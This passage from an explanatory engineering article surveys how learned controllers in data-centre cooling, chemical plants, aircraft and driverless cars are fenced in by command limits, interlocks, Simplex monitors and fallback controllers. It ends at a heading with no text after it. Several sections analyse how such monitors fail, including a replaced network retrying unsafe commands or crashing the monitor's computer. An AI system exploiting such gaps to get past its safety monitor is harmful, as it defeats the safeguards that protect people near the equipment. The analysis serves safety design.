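where v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. Whatever v turns out to be, the command stays between a_min and a_max and changes by no more than Δ in each 30-second step. The team based the range on past operation.

The formula keeps fan and valve commands within limits but doesn't guarantee a temperature. After the learning phase, the controller kept the same command limits and treated temperature as a target, with a growing penalty for missing it. Lazic and colleagues estimated that the controller could save about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling costs, but they ran each version for only about a day and wanted longer tests.

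Luo and colleagues gave their controller 24 constraints on temperatures and other measurements, as well as 59 on commands. The controller considered only commands that met the command constraints, so those always held. The measurement constraints held only if its predictions were right. It met them most of the time, about as often as the sites' ordinary rules did. It used about 9 per cent less energy than those rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Each trial lasted three months, during which it and the rules alternated daily.

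The team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run and let the network choose the other settings. A chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours, so turning one off at the wrong moment could leave a building short of cooling for that long.

The plant also ran on the ordinary rules by default. It returned to them automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. A person then had to switch the learned controller back on.

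### How limits fail

The effect of a limit on a setpoint depends on the accuracy of the sensor behind it. At one of the sites in Luo and colleagues' trials, the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water at 43°F. The learned controller learned to use a setpoint of 47°F, which saved energy and still met the limit. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water at 47°F, above the limit.

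A simple range check would miss the error if the chiller's sensor read too low. With a reading 2°F too low, a permitted setpoint of 45°F would produce water at 47°F. The sensor in the pipe should detect this, but if that sensor is wrong too, every check that uses it can miss the violation. Lazic and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the median of several nearby sensors, so one faulty reading in a group of three can't move the result outside the range of the other two. Chemical plants often also use separate interlocks, which stop equipment when a limit is crossed.

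Settings that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. One of Luo and colleagues' sites could run zero to three chillers with their compressors on, and zero to three in "free cooling", which relies on cold weather. Either number can reasonably be zero, but if both are, there is no cooling. Checking each number separately would allow this, so somebody has to write a rule for the pair. With 12 commands there are 66 pairs, and some dangers may involve three or more settings.

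Facility managers could easily recognise bad situations but struggled to list them all in advance. Adding more rules created conflicts that left the controller with no permitted command. The team had to work through these conflicts with the building-controls company Trane and relax some constraints.

### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

Google's 2018 post is still its most detailed public account of these safeguards. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes machine learning across Google's worldwide fleet but repeats the 2016 savings figure. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls that result the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that savings at different sites are not always comparable.

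Meta limits its controller to one setting, the airflow into the server area (*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). The permitted ranges for temperature, 18 to 30°C, and humidity, 13 to 80 per cent, stay fixed. Meta trained the controller in a simulator, which had an average error of 1.3°F in supply air temperature when Meta (2022) compared it with 24 days of real data. During a pilot that began in 2021, fan energy fell by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and the company reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. By 2024 it was extending the system to its other existing data centres. The 2024 post doesn't describe a fallback or an override.

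*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,000 hours of control in two working server rooms in China. The operator first let the team control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The system cut the cooling units' energy use relative to the server load by 14 to 21 per cent, and the team observed no violation of the 25°C limit.

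Zhan and colleagues' controller sends the average of its last five outputs to the fans and valves, which acts similarly to a rate limit. If the network's output for a fan drops from 100 to 0 per cent, the command falls by only 20 percentage points in the first cycle, but it reaches zero if the fault lasts for five cycles. The system writes its commands directly to the cooling units, and they don't describe a separate check in between. Temperature enters the policy's training as a penalty, so their case that the hall won't overheat depends mostly on the record from live operation and, in the early stages, on the units that remained under ordinary control.

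Some newer data centres cool their chips with liquid, and Phaidra sells learned controllers for them. Its chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote both of Google's posts. The controller uses the racks' power readings to adjust the coolant before its temperature changes. Phaidra (2026) reports that this reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned ordinary controllers. It also reports that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled fleet. These are the vendor's figures, and the announcement doesn't specify any command limits or fallback.

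*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned cooling, reports that most liquid-cooling systems still use fixed control logic. Learned control could help most when the load changes quickly, but a fast change also leaves much less time to correct a mistake. Phaidra describes loads that jump from idle to full power within seconds, while ordinary cooling control takes three to five minutes to respond. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) puts the power of a modern rack at up to 200 kilowatts, compared with the 10 to 20 that traditional data centres were designed for. A single coolant unit can serve a whole computing cluster, so one bad command can affect many machines.

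If the time constant in the worked example were one minute instead of 20, the hottest spot would pass 26°C about 42 seconds after a sudden change that led to the same final temperature, and 27°C after about 83 seconds. A controller that reads its sensors every five minutes could miss the whole event, and an operator would have little chance to step in. The safeguard would have to be automatic and close to the equipment. The chips already have one, since they slow themselves down when they get too hot, whatever the cooling controller does.

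## Operators and interlocks in chemical plants

A chemical plant can hold tonnes of flammable material under pressure, so limiting a controller's commands is not enough protection. Engineers have long added alarms, automatic shutdown systems and relief valves because ordinary controllers and human operators also make dangerous mistakes. Most of these safeguards are already in place when a company installs a learned controller.

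### The layers around a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, the lighter substances rise as vapour, and the heavier ones drain away. If too much liquid collects at the bottom, it can flood the column and block the vapour.

The innermost layer of protection is the basic process control system, which keeps levels, temperatures and pressures near their targets. It usually runs on a distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that operators use to run the plant. A learned controller belongs to this layer, where it takes over from an ordinary control loop or from an operator who set a valve by hand.

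If a measurement drifts too far, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator decides what to do. If the drift continues, a safety shutdown system automatically stops the process (a "trip"), for example by cutting off the feed and the steam. The shutdown system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves. Plants also use interlocks, which are fixed rules that block or force an action, such as preventing a pump from starting while its outlet is closed. Some interlocks run in the shutdown system and others in the distributed control system (DCS).

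The last layer is a relief valve. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the column is high enough to push it open, so it needs no sensor, electricity or software. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives relief valves as an example of using different technologies to make safeguards less likely to fail for the same reason.

### Why the shutdown system is separate

Engineers often estimate the combined effect of the layers by multiplying, a method called layer of protection analysis. If a dangerous upset starts f times a year, and the operator, the shutdown system and the relief valve fail to stop it with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the harmful outcome occurs F times a year:

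F = f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose an upset starts once in ten years, the operator fails to stop it one time in 10, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. Then F = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per year.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the controller, the alarm and the shutdown system share a level sensor, and that sensor's failure starts the upset, only the relief valve is left to protect the plant, and F rises to one in a thousand. According to the 61508 Association (2017), plants normally separate the shutdown system from basic control under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, partly to reduce such shared failures.

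Safety standards grade a shutdown function by its safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails between 1% and 10% of the times the plant needs it, and each higher level cuts that failure rate by a factor of ten. Guidelines from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, which reflect the discussion as of March 2021, prohibit a learned component from performing any safety function of SIL 2 or above. In their example of reinforcement learning for plant operation, independent systems keep the plant safe, so the learned component has no SIL. Its designers must still limit its output range and test it before it goes into operation.

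The guidelines are stricter when nobody checks the output. If a wrong output could cause slight injuries, a simple rating is usually enough as long as an operator makes the final decision. If the output goes straight to the plant, designers usually have to carry out a full SIL assessment.

### The column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case is a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business is now ENEOS Materials. Neither ordinary feedback control nor model-based control could manage two of the column's valves. Operators therefore adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global's report of a 2026 talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura. They had to keep the liquid level steady while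 replacing as much steam as possible with waste heat, and rain or snow could upset the balance.

JSR and the control-system maker Yokogawa gave this task to FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), an RL algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed in 2018. The algorithm set the valve positions directly, without the ordinary local controller that often sits between a learned controller and the equipment in a data centre.

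The companies trained the policy on a simulator of the plant, then checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. These data covered a year, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). The companies next ran the policy on live data and checked whether its instructions satisfied experienced operators. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). If engineers couldn't explain the policy's behaviour, they went back to training it.

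The policy had direct control for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it at any time. Yokogawa (2022) also lists planned responses to a malfunction among the safety measures. Sakura said that the policy "was never the only safety barrier". He reported that nobody took over manually in that time and that all the product met its specification.

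None of these accounts mentions a formal guarantee for the policy, which is not unusual. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge for RL in process control. At Yokkaichi, the fixed limits and interlocks outside the policy enforced the constraints.

### What the operating record supports

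After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, and the plant formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026, Sakura had reported more than four years of use without problems related to the model.

Thirty-five days is too short to reveal rare faults, but the four-year record is much stronger evidence. A controller that caused a dangerous upset once a year on average would have only about a 2 per cent chance of running for four years without one. If it caused one every ten years on average, that chance would be about two in three, and one upset in ten years is too many for a plant without a shutdown system.

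It is also unclear how much of the record comes from a single controller. According to Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later account based on interviews with plant staff, reports that a revised model started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. If the later account is right, the 35-day trial tested an earlier version.

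The case for safety at Yokkaichi would hold without the 35-day record, because the plant already had to be safe when an operator set a valve wrongly. Without the shutdown system and the other interlocks, safety would depend on a policy that nobody has proved safe and on people noticing its mistakes in time. The published accounts don't specify which interlocks protect the column, or whether they run separately from the DCS that carries out the policy's commands, so an outsider can't tell how independent this protection is.

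### Other plants

In October 2025, Yokogawa and Aramco announced that several FKDPP controllers were running part of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. That part of the plant washes natural gas with an amine solution to remove acidic gases, then uses steam to clean the solution for reuse. As at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator and connected them to the existing DCS so that the plant's safety functions still applied. The company introduced them in three phases, section by section.

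Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that early results at Fadhili include 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less electricity use and much less manual intervention. These figures come from the companies' announcement, in which Aramco's executive gives no measurements, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Fadhili is therefore weaker evidence than Yokkaichi, where the plant's own staff have described several years of use.

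In 2021, the Liaison Council summarised the design of a learned controller planned by the oil company ENEOS and the AI firm Preferred Networks. This controller would also send its output directly to the plant, but it would have to indicate when the plant is in a state outside its training data. This could warn operators before any measurement reaches an alarm limit. The warning depends on how well the controller recognises unfamiliar states, so the design also limits the output range and keeps the interlocks and safety valves.

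### An upset, minute by minute

In a hypothetical column, a learned controller adjusts the outlet valve to keep the liquid at the bottom at 50 per cent of the measured range. The valve is normally half open, and for each percentage point that it closes from there, the level rises by 0.1 points a minute. The controller develops a fault and commands the valve to close completely.

A command limit keeps the valve at least 30 per cent open, so the level rises by 2 points a minute instead of 5.

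| Event | Time with command limit | Time without |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 0 min | 0 min |
| Alarm at 70 per cent | 10 min | 4 min |
| Automatic trip at 90 per cent | 20 min | 8 min |
| Level at 100 per cent, if the trip fails | 25 min | 10 min |

Suppose the limit is in place and the operator needs six minutes after the alarm to find the cause, switch off the learned controller and open the valve to 70 per cent. The level peaks at 82 per cent and returns to 50 per cent 32 minutes after the fault began. If the operator does nothing, the shutdown system cuts off the feed and the steam at 20 minutes. If the shutdown system also fails, liquid backs up into the column, and the relief valve opens if the pressure reaches its setting.

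If the level sensor instead sticks at 40 per cent, a controller that is working correctly will close the outlet valve as far as it can to raise the level. The alarm uses the same reading, so it never sounds, and the operator's screen shows a level slightly below target. The shutdown system has its own sensor and still trips the column at 20 minutes.

### Can the operator count as a safeguard?

In the example, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the trip. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for a response from the control room, and much longer if somebody has to go out to the equipment. Ten minutes is barely enough, and the four minutes available without the command limit are too few. The command limit gives the operator a chance to stop the upset but doesn't stop it by itself.

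The operator also spends some of that time on other alarms. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists nuisance alarms and alarm floods among the problems that affect an operator's response. If an upset sets off 60 alarms in ten minutes, the operator has an average of ten seconds for each one. In guidance slides, HSE (2016) does not count operators as an independent layer if they have other demands on their time or rely on the control system's own sensor and alarm. By this standard, the operator in the stuck-sensor example is not an independent layer.

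Learned control may also make operators less able to take over. Plant staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they can always stop the policy and "go back to normal DCS operation". But the DCS could not control these two valves automatically, so going back means adjusting them by hand. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would make about 140,000 in four years of continuous running. They no longer get this practice, and newer staff may never have run the column by hand for long. The accounts from Yokkaichi don't mention regular manual practice.

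Operators also have to recognise when the policy makes a mistake. Staff said the policy moved valves in ways that people would never think of, which makes a fault harder to tell from a clever move. During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the policy. They were paying attention but unsure whether to act, and a phone call takes up part of a ten-minute window. Operators have since grown comfortable with the policy. Four good years justify some of that trust, but it may also make them slower to step in.

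The usual reply is that the shutdown system doesn't rely on the operator, and for the most dangerous outcomes this is a good reply. In the earlier calculation, removing the operator makes the harmful outcome ten times as frequent, while removing the shutdown system makes it a hundred times as frequent.

However, the shutdown system covers only dangers for which somebody has installed a sensor and set a limit. It won't respond to a slightly impure product, for example. The protection it gives also depends on how often the plant needs it. If a poor policy caused an upset every month instead of once in ten years, the harmful outcome would be 120 times as frequent with the same shutdown system. Operators make shutdowns rarer by correcting problems before they reach the trip point. This also saves money, because restarting a plant after an unexpected shutdown is expensive even when there was no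 accident, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's guidelines.

A plant could check how much it still depends on its operators by counting alarms, manual stops and trips before and after the learned controller took over. The published accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili don't include these counts.

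## Switching to a backup controller

A machine that can't safely be shut off needs a second controller that can take over from the learned one. A shutdown system can make a distillation column safe by cutting off the feed and the steam, but a driverless car at speed still has to brake and steer, and an aircraft has to keep flying. The best-known arrangement for switching to a second controller is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Zheng and colleagues still chose it in 2026 as the last layer of protection for machines that use large pretrained models.

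### How Simplex works

At each check, perhaps ten times a second, four things happen:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to by the next check.
3. The switching rule compares that state with the states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe.
4. If the predicted state is one of them, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

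*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system with a backup controller to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Engineers call the states in step 3 recoverable. A machine can be within all its limits and still not be in a recoverable state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the set R of recoverable states. Every state in R satisfies all the safety limits, and a machine that starts in R stays in R under the backup controller.

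The learned controller may stay in charge only if

F(x, a, w) ∈ R for every permitted command a and every disturbance w in the model

where x is the current state and F gives the state one check interval later. The machine must also stay within its limits between the two checks. If the monitor can see the proposed command, it only has to test that one. If it can't, it has to assume the worst permitted command.

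Suppose the machine starts in R. If the condition holds, the machine will still be in R at the next check. If the condition fails, the backup controller takes over while the machine is still in R, where the backup works. The machine therefore never leaves R, whatever the network's weights are.

Finding R is the hard part. Engineers can calculate it in advance and store it, much as the ACAS Xu hybrid stores the regions where it uses the table. Alternatively, they can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check, as some trajectory checks in driverless cars do. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that the first method becomes intractable for complex machines, while the second loses accuracy as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. The simulation must also end in a state that the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or flying in circles for an aeroplane.

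### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². Between the last successful check and the moment the brakes take hold, 0.2 seconds pass. This delay τ includes the check interval, the computing time and the response of the brakes. With speed v and braking b, the car needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/2b = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 12 m

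If a wet road halves the grip, the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², and it needs 22 m to stop. A monitor set to switch at 12 m would work exactly as designed, and the car would still hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

The calculation also assumes that the car's speed stays constant during the delay. If the learned controller can accelerate the car at 2 m/s², the car could be moving at 10.4 m/s when the brakes engage.

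| Distance needed to stop | Full grip | Half grip |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay | 12.0 m | 22.0 m |
| Accelerating during the delay | 12.9 m | 23.7 m |

Without the extra 0.9 m, the switch would happen at 12 m and the car would hit the wall at about 3 m/s, even with full grip. The switching condition therefore has to account for the worst command the learned controller is permitted to give. Limiting how hard that controller may accelerate lets the monitor switch later.

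Switching at 24 m would cover all four cases, though on a dry road the backup would brake about twice as far from the wall as it needs to. The monitor could adjust the switching distance to the measured grip, but the safety argument would then depend on that measurement.

### Switching back and forth

Once the backup has slowed the car, the condition holds again and the monitor could return control immediately. If the learned controller then accelerates towards the wall, the backup has to take over again moments later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that this chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant. Fast switching can also make a machine unstable, even when each controller is stable by itself.

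One remedy is to keep the backup controller active until a separate release condition is met. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a minimum time under the backup so that the machine settles before the learned controller resumes control.

Another is to blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

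where λ rises smoothly from near 0, far from any limit, to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. In September 2024 they tested this on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. In 14 tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

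Blending didn't completely remove the back-and-forth. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback of safety filters and says that blended designs are hard to certify. It favors Simplex for machines with limited computing power.

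### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot, who takes the place of the learned controller as the part that nobody can verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

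Auto GCAS is designed to switch late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts within 1.5 seconds of the last moment the aircraft could still avoid the ground. Their requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can disable the system, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make them turn it off.

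In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flying into terrain, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. Crews were still maintaining it on F-16s in May 2026, according to Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

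These cases are strong evidence that a simple backup can save an aircraft when its main controller has failed completely. In the 2016 dive, neither the pilot nor the instructor could have saved the aircraft. But a count of saves leaves out the times when the system failed or was off. Pilots also rarely need the backup, whereas a poor network might fly the aircraft toward the ground every day and so test the backup far more often than pilots have.

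### Learned agents on the X-62A

In December 2022, learned controllers began flying the X-62A in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA (2023) lists agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The agents had learned to dogfight by trial and error in simulation. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites officials who described "billions" of simulations. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers added such rules before the agents flew.

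The X-62A made 21 test flights by September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The agents flew dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots, first defensively and then nose to nose, and the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any time but never had to take over. Officials wouldn't say how often the agents won.

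The X-62A has built-in safeguards in addition to its pilots. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe them in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, written to plan a different test. The aircraft confines experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. If an experiment crosses certain limits, automatic trips switch off the experimental controller and restore ordinary F-16 handling. These safeguards are part of the aircraft, so they presumably protected the ACE flights too. Breaking Defense also mentions fail-safes in the dogfights.

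The automatic trips may have mattered most at close range. If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed of the two aircraft, they would cover 2,000 ft in just over a second, and a safety pilot could hardly notice and correct a fault in that time. Kohler doesn't say whether any automatic trips occurred, so the lack of manual takeovers doesn't show that the agents stayed within every limit.

Without the pilots and the trips, the safety case would have relied on simulation and a short flight record. An agent that needed rescuing on 13 per cent of flights would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 21 flights without a rescue. The software also kept changing, so the flights didn't all test the same controller.

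None of these accounts attributes the agents' safety to a formal guarantee. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter with a formal guarantee around a network trained by RL, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Singletary and colleagues flew a filter on the real aircraft, but it supervised a human.

### Can engineers replace the network and keep the argument?

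Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, builds on this kind of architecture, in which the system can switch to a backup controller.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a safety guarantee still holds after the network is replaced, even by one built to defeat the monitor. Every command must pass through the monitor before it reaches the machinery. The monitor must also be reliable across the whole set of commands it would allow, because a network may try again after a rejection. If the monitor wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe commands, with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent after ten unsafe proposals and 92 per cent after 50. A new network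 that retries more often could therefore undermine the safety argument even though the monitor hasn't changed.

The classic Simplex proof avoids this problem because it assumes one proposal per check, a fixed rule and perfect knowledge of the state. Real sensors give only a range of possible states. If a fixed rule allows only commands that are safe throughout that range, Wan and colleagues show that

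P(violation) ≤ Γ + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range, and η is the remaining risk in the design of the backup.

The guarantee can fail if the controller changes after Γ is set. Suppose engineers calibrate a car's grip estimate on journeys driven by a gentle network, then replace it with one that corners hard. The estimate may be less accurate in the new conditions, so the old value of Γ no longer applies. The argument holds only if the estimate is valid however the car is driven.

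Some states also look too similar for any monitor to tell apart. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, carrying on for another moment is safe with full grip and unsafe with half grip. Let α be the probability that the monitor allows an unsafe command on the slippery road, and β the probability that it refuses to carry on when the road is dry. The number δ measures how different the sensor readings are on the two roads, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Wan and colleagues prove that

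α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the monitor intervenes on 5 per cent of dry approaches, it will let the car continue on at least 85 per cent of slippery ones. A better network can't change this. The engineers can add a sensor that distinguishes the roads, keep the car off slippery roads, or have the monitor switch to the backup controller early on both kinds of road.

Even a sound safety argument covers only the limits that the monitor checks. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty orders, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44 per cent of runs, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that also checked the mission's rules raised this to 73 per cent.

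### Faults shared by the monitor and the controller

If the learned controller and the monitor share a sensor, a fault in that sensor can make both fail. They can also share a design mistake. If engineers train the learned controller in a simulator that overestimates grip, and then use the same simulator to set the switching distance, the monitor will switch too late in the same conditions that the learned controller is unprepared for.

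A learned controller that shares a computer with its monitor and backup controller can disable them by crashing the computer, even if it never proposes an unsafe command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup controller run correctly in every control cycle. The guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes either of them.

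The backup can also cause an accident when its data are wrong. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that signals keep arriving and that their values are plausible, and it won't start a recovery if a unit it relies on has failed. This is reasonable when a conscious pilot is flying the aircraft. In a car without a driver, the same response would leave the learned controller in charge with nothing to override it, so the car needs another way to stop safely when the monitor fails.

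## Fallback layers and safe stops in driverless cars

The engineers who build a driverless taxi have to decide in advance what it will do when its driving software can't handle a situation. Usually they have it stop. That works well on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous in front of a fire engine. Moving out of the way before stopping can be worse if somebody is lying under the car.

### One planning cycle

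Waymo leads the robotaxi industry and has published an outline of its design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the car turns sensor readings into movement roughly as follows:

1. One network combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and a more detailed numerical description of the scene.
2. A slower network, trained using Google's Gemini, looks for unusual situations in the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this network can prompt the car to take another route.
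3. A third component predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point.
4. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory.
5. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If not, the car needs something else to do.

The validation layer resembles the monitor in a Simplex system, but it uses more than hand-written rules. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described it as "AI-based". The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to enforce hard physical limits and traffic laws. A hard limit is easy to analyse by itself, but if a learned component decides when the limit applies, engineers also need evidence about that component.

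Waymo calls the layer independent, but the third component also produces signals for validating the trajectory. The company doesn't say whether the layer has its own perception. If the layer uses the same list of objects as the learned driver, neither can account for a pedestrian missing from that list.

Waymo also doesn't describe what the car does after a rejection. One option is to choose from several candidates, as the self-driving truck company Aurora does. Its *Future of AI in Self-Driving* calls this a "Proposer-Ranker" architecture. If no candidate is acceptable, the car has to brake.

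### How much room to leave

A checker needs limits that it can test immediately. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving and driver-assistance systems. The first RSS rule is not to hit the car in front.

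In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate b, which is lower than B. If the rear car starts at speed v, it covers vρ + ½aρ² before it brakes, by which time its speed is v + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aρ)²/2b. The front car, starting at speed u, travels u²/2B before it stops. The gap therefore has to be at least

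d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently. Once it is the faster car, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. Then

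d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

which is about two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that very cautious values would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to help set them.

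RSS guarantees that a car will never hit the one in front if it starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small. This assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks the guarantee with a theorem prover. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule, so it would still hold if engineers replaced one neural network with another.

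The guarantee doesn't prevent other drivers from causing a crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that no rule can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

The formula also assumes that the measured gap and both speeds are correct. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the sensors measure 20 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 40.4 m instead of the required 51.3 m, so a car that leaves that gap is about 11 m too close. If perception misses the front car completely, there is no gap to check. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds that the car needs to know about the road and both vehicles' physical properties, which vary widely.

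Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and use independent sensing systems. Their target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to test directly. Two independent systems that each make a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours would both be wrong about once in a billion hours, so they think roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving could be enough. As with the layers in a chemical plant, the error rates can't simply be multiplied if the same conditions, such as thick fog, cause errors in both systems.

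### Choosing where to stop

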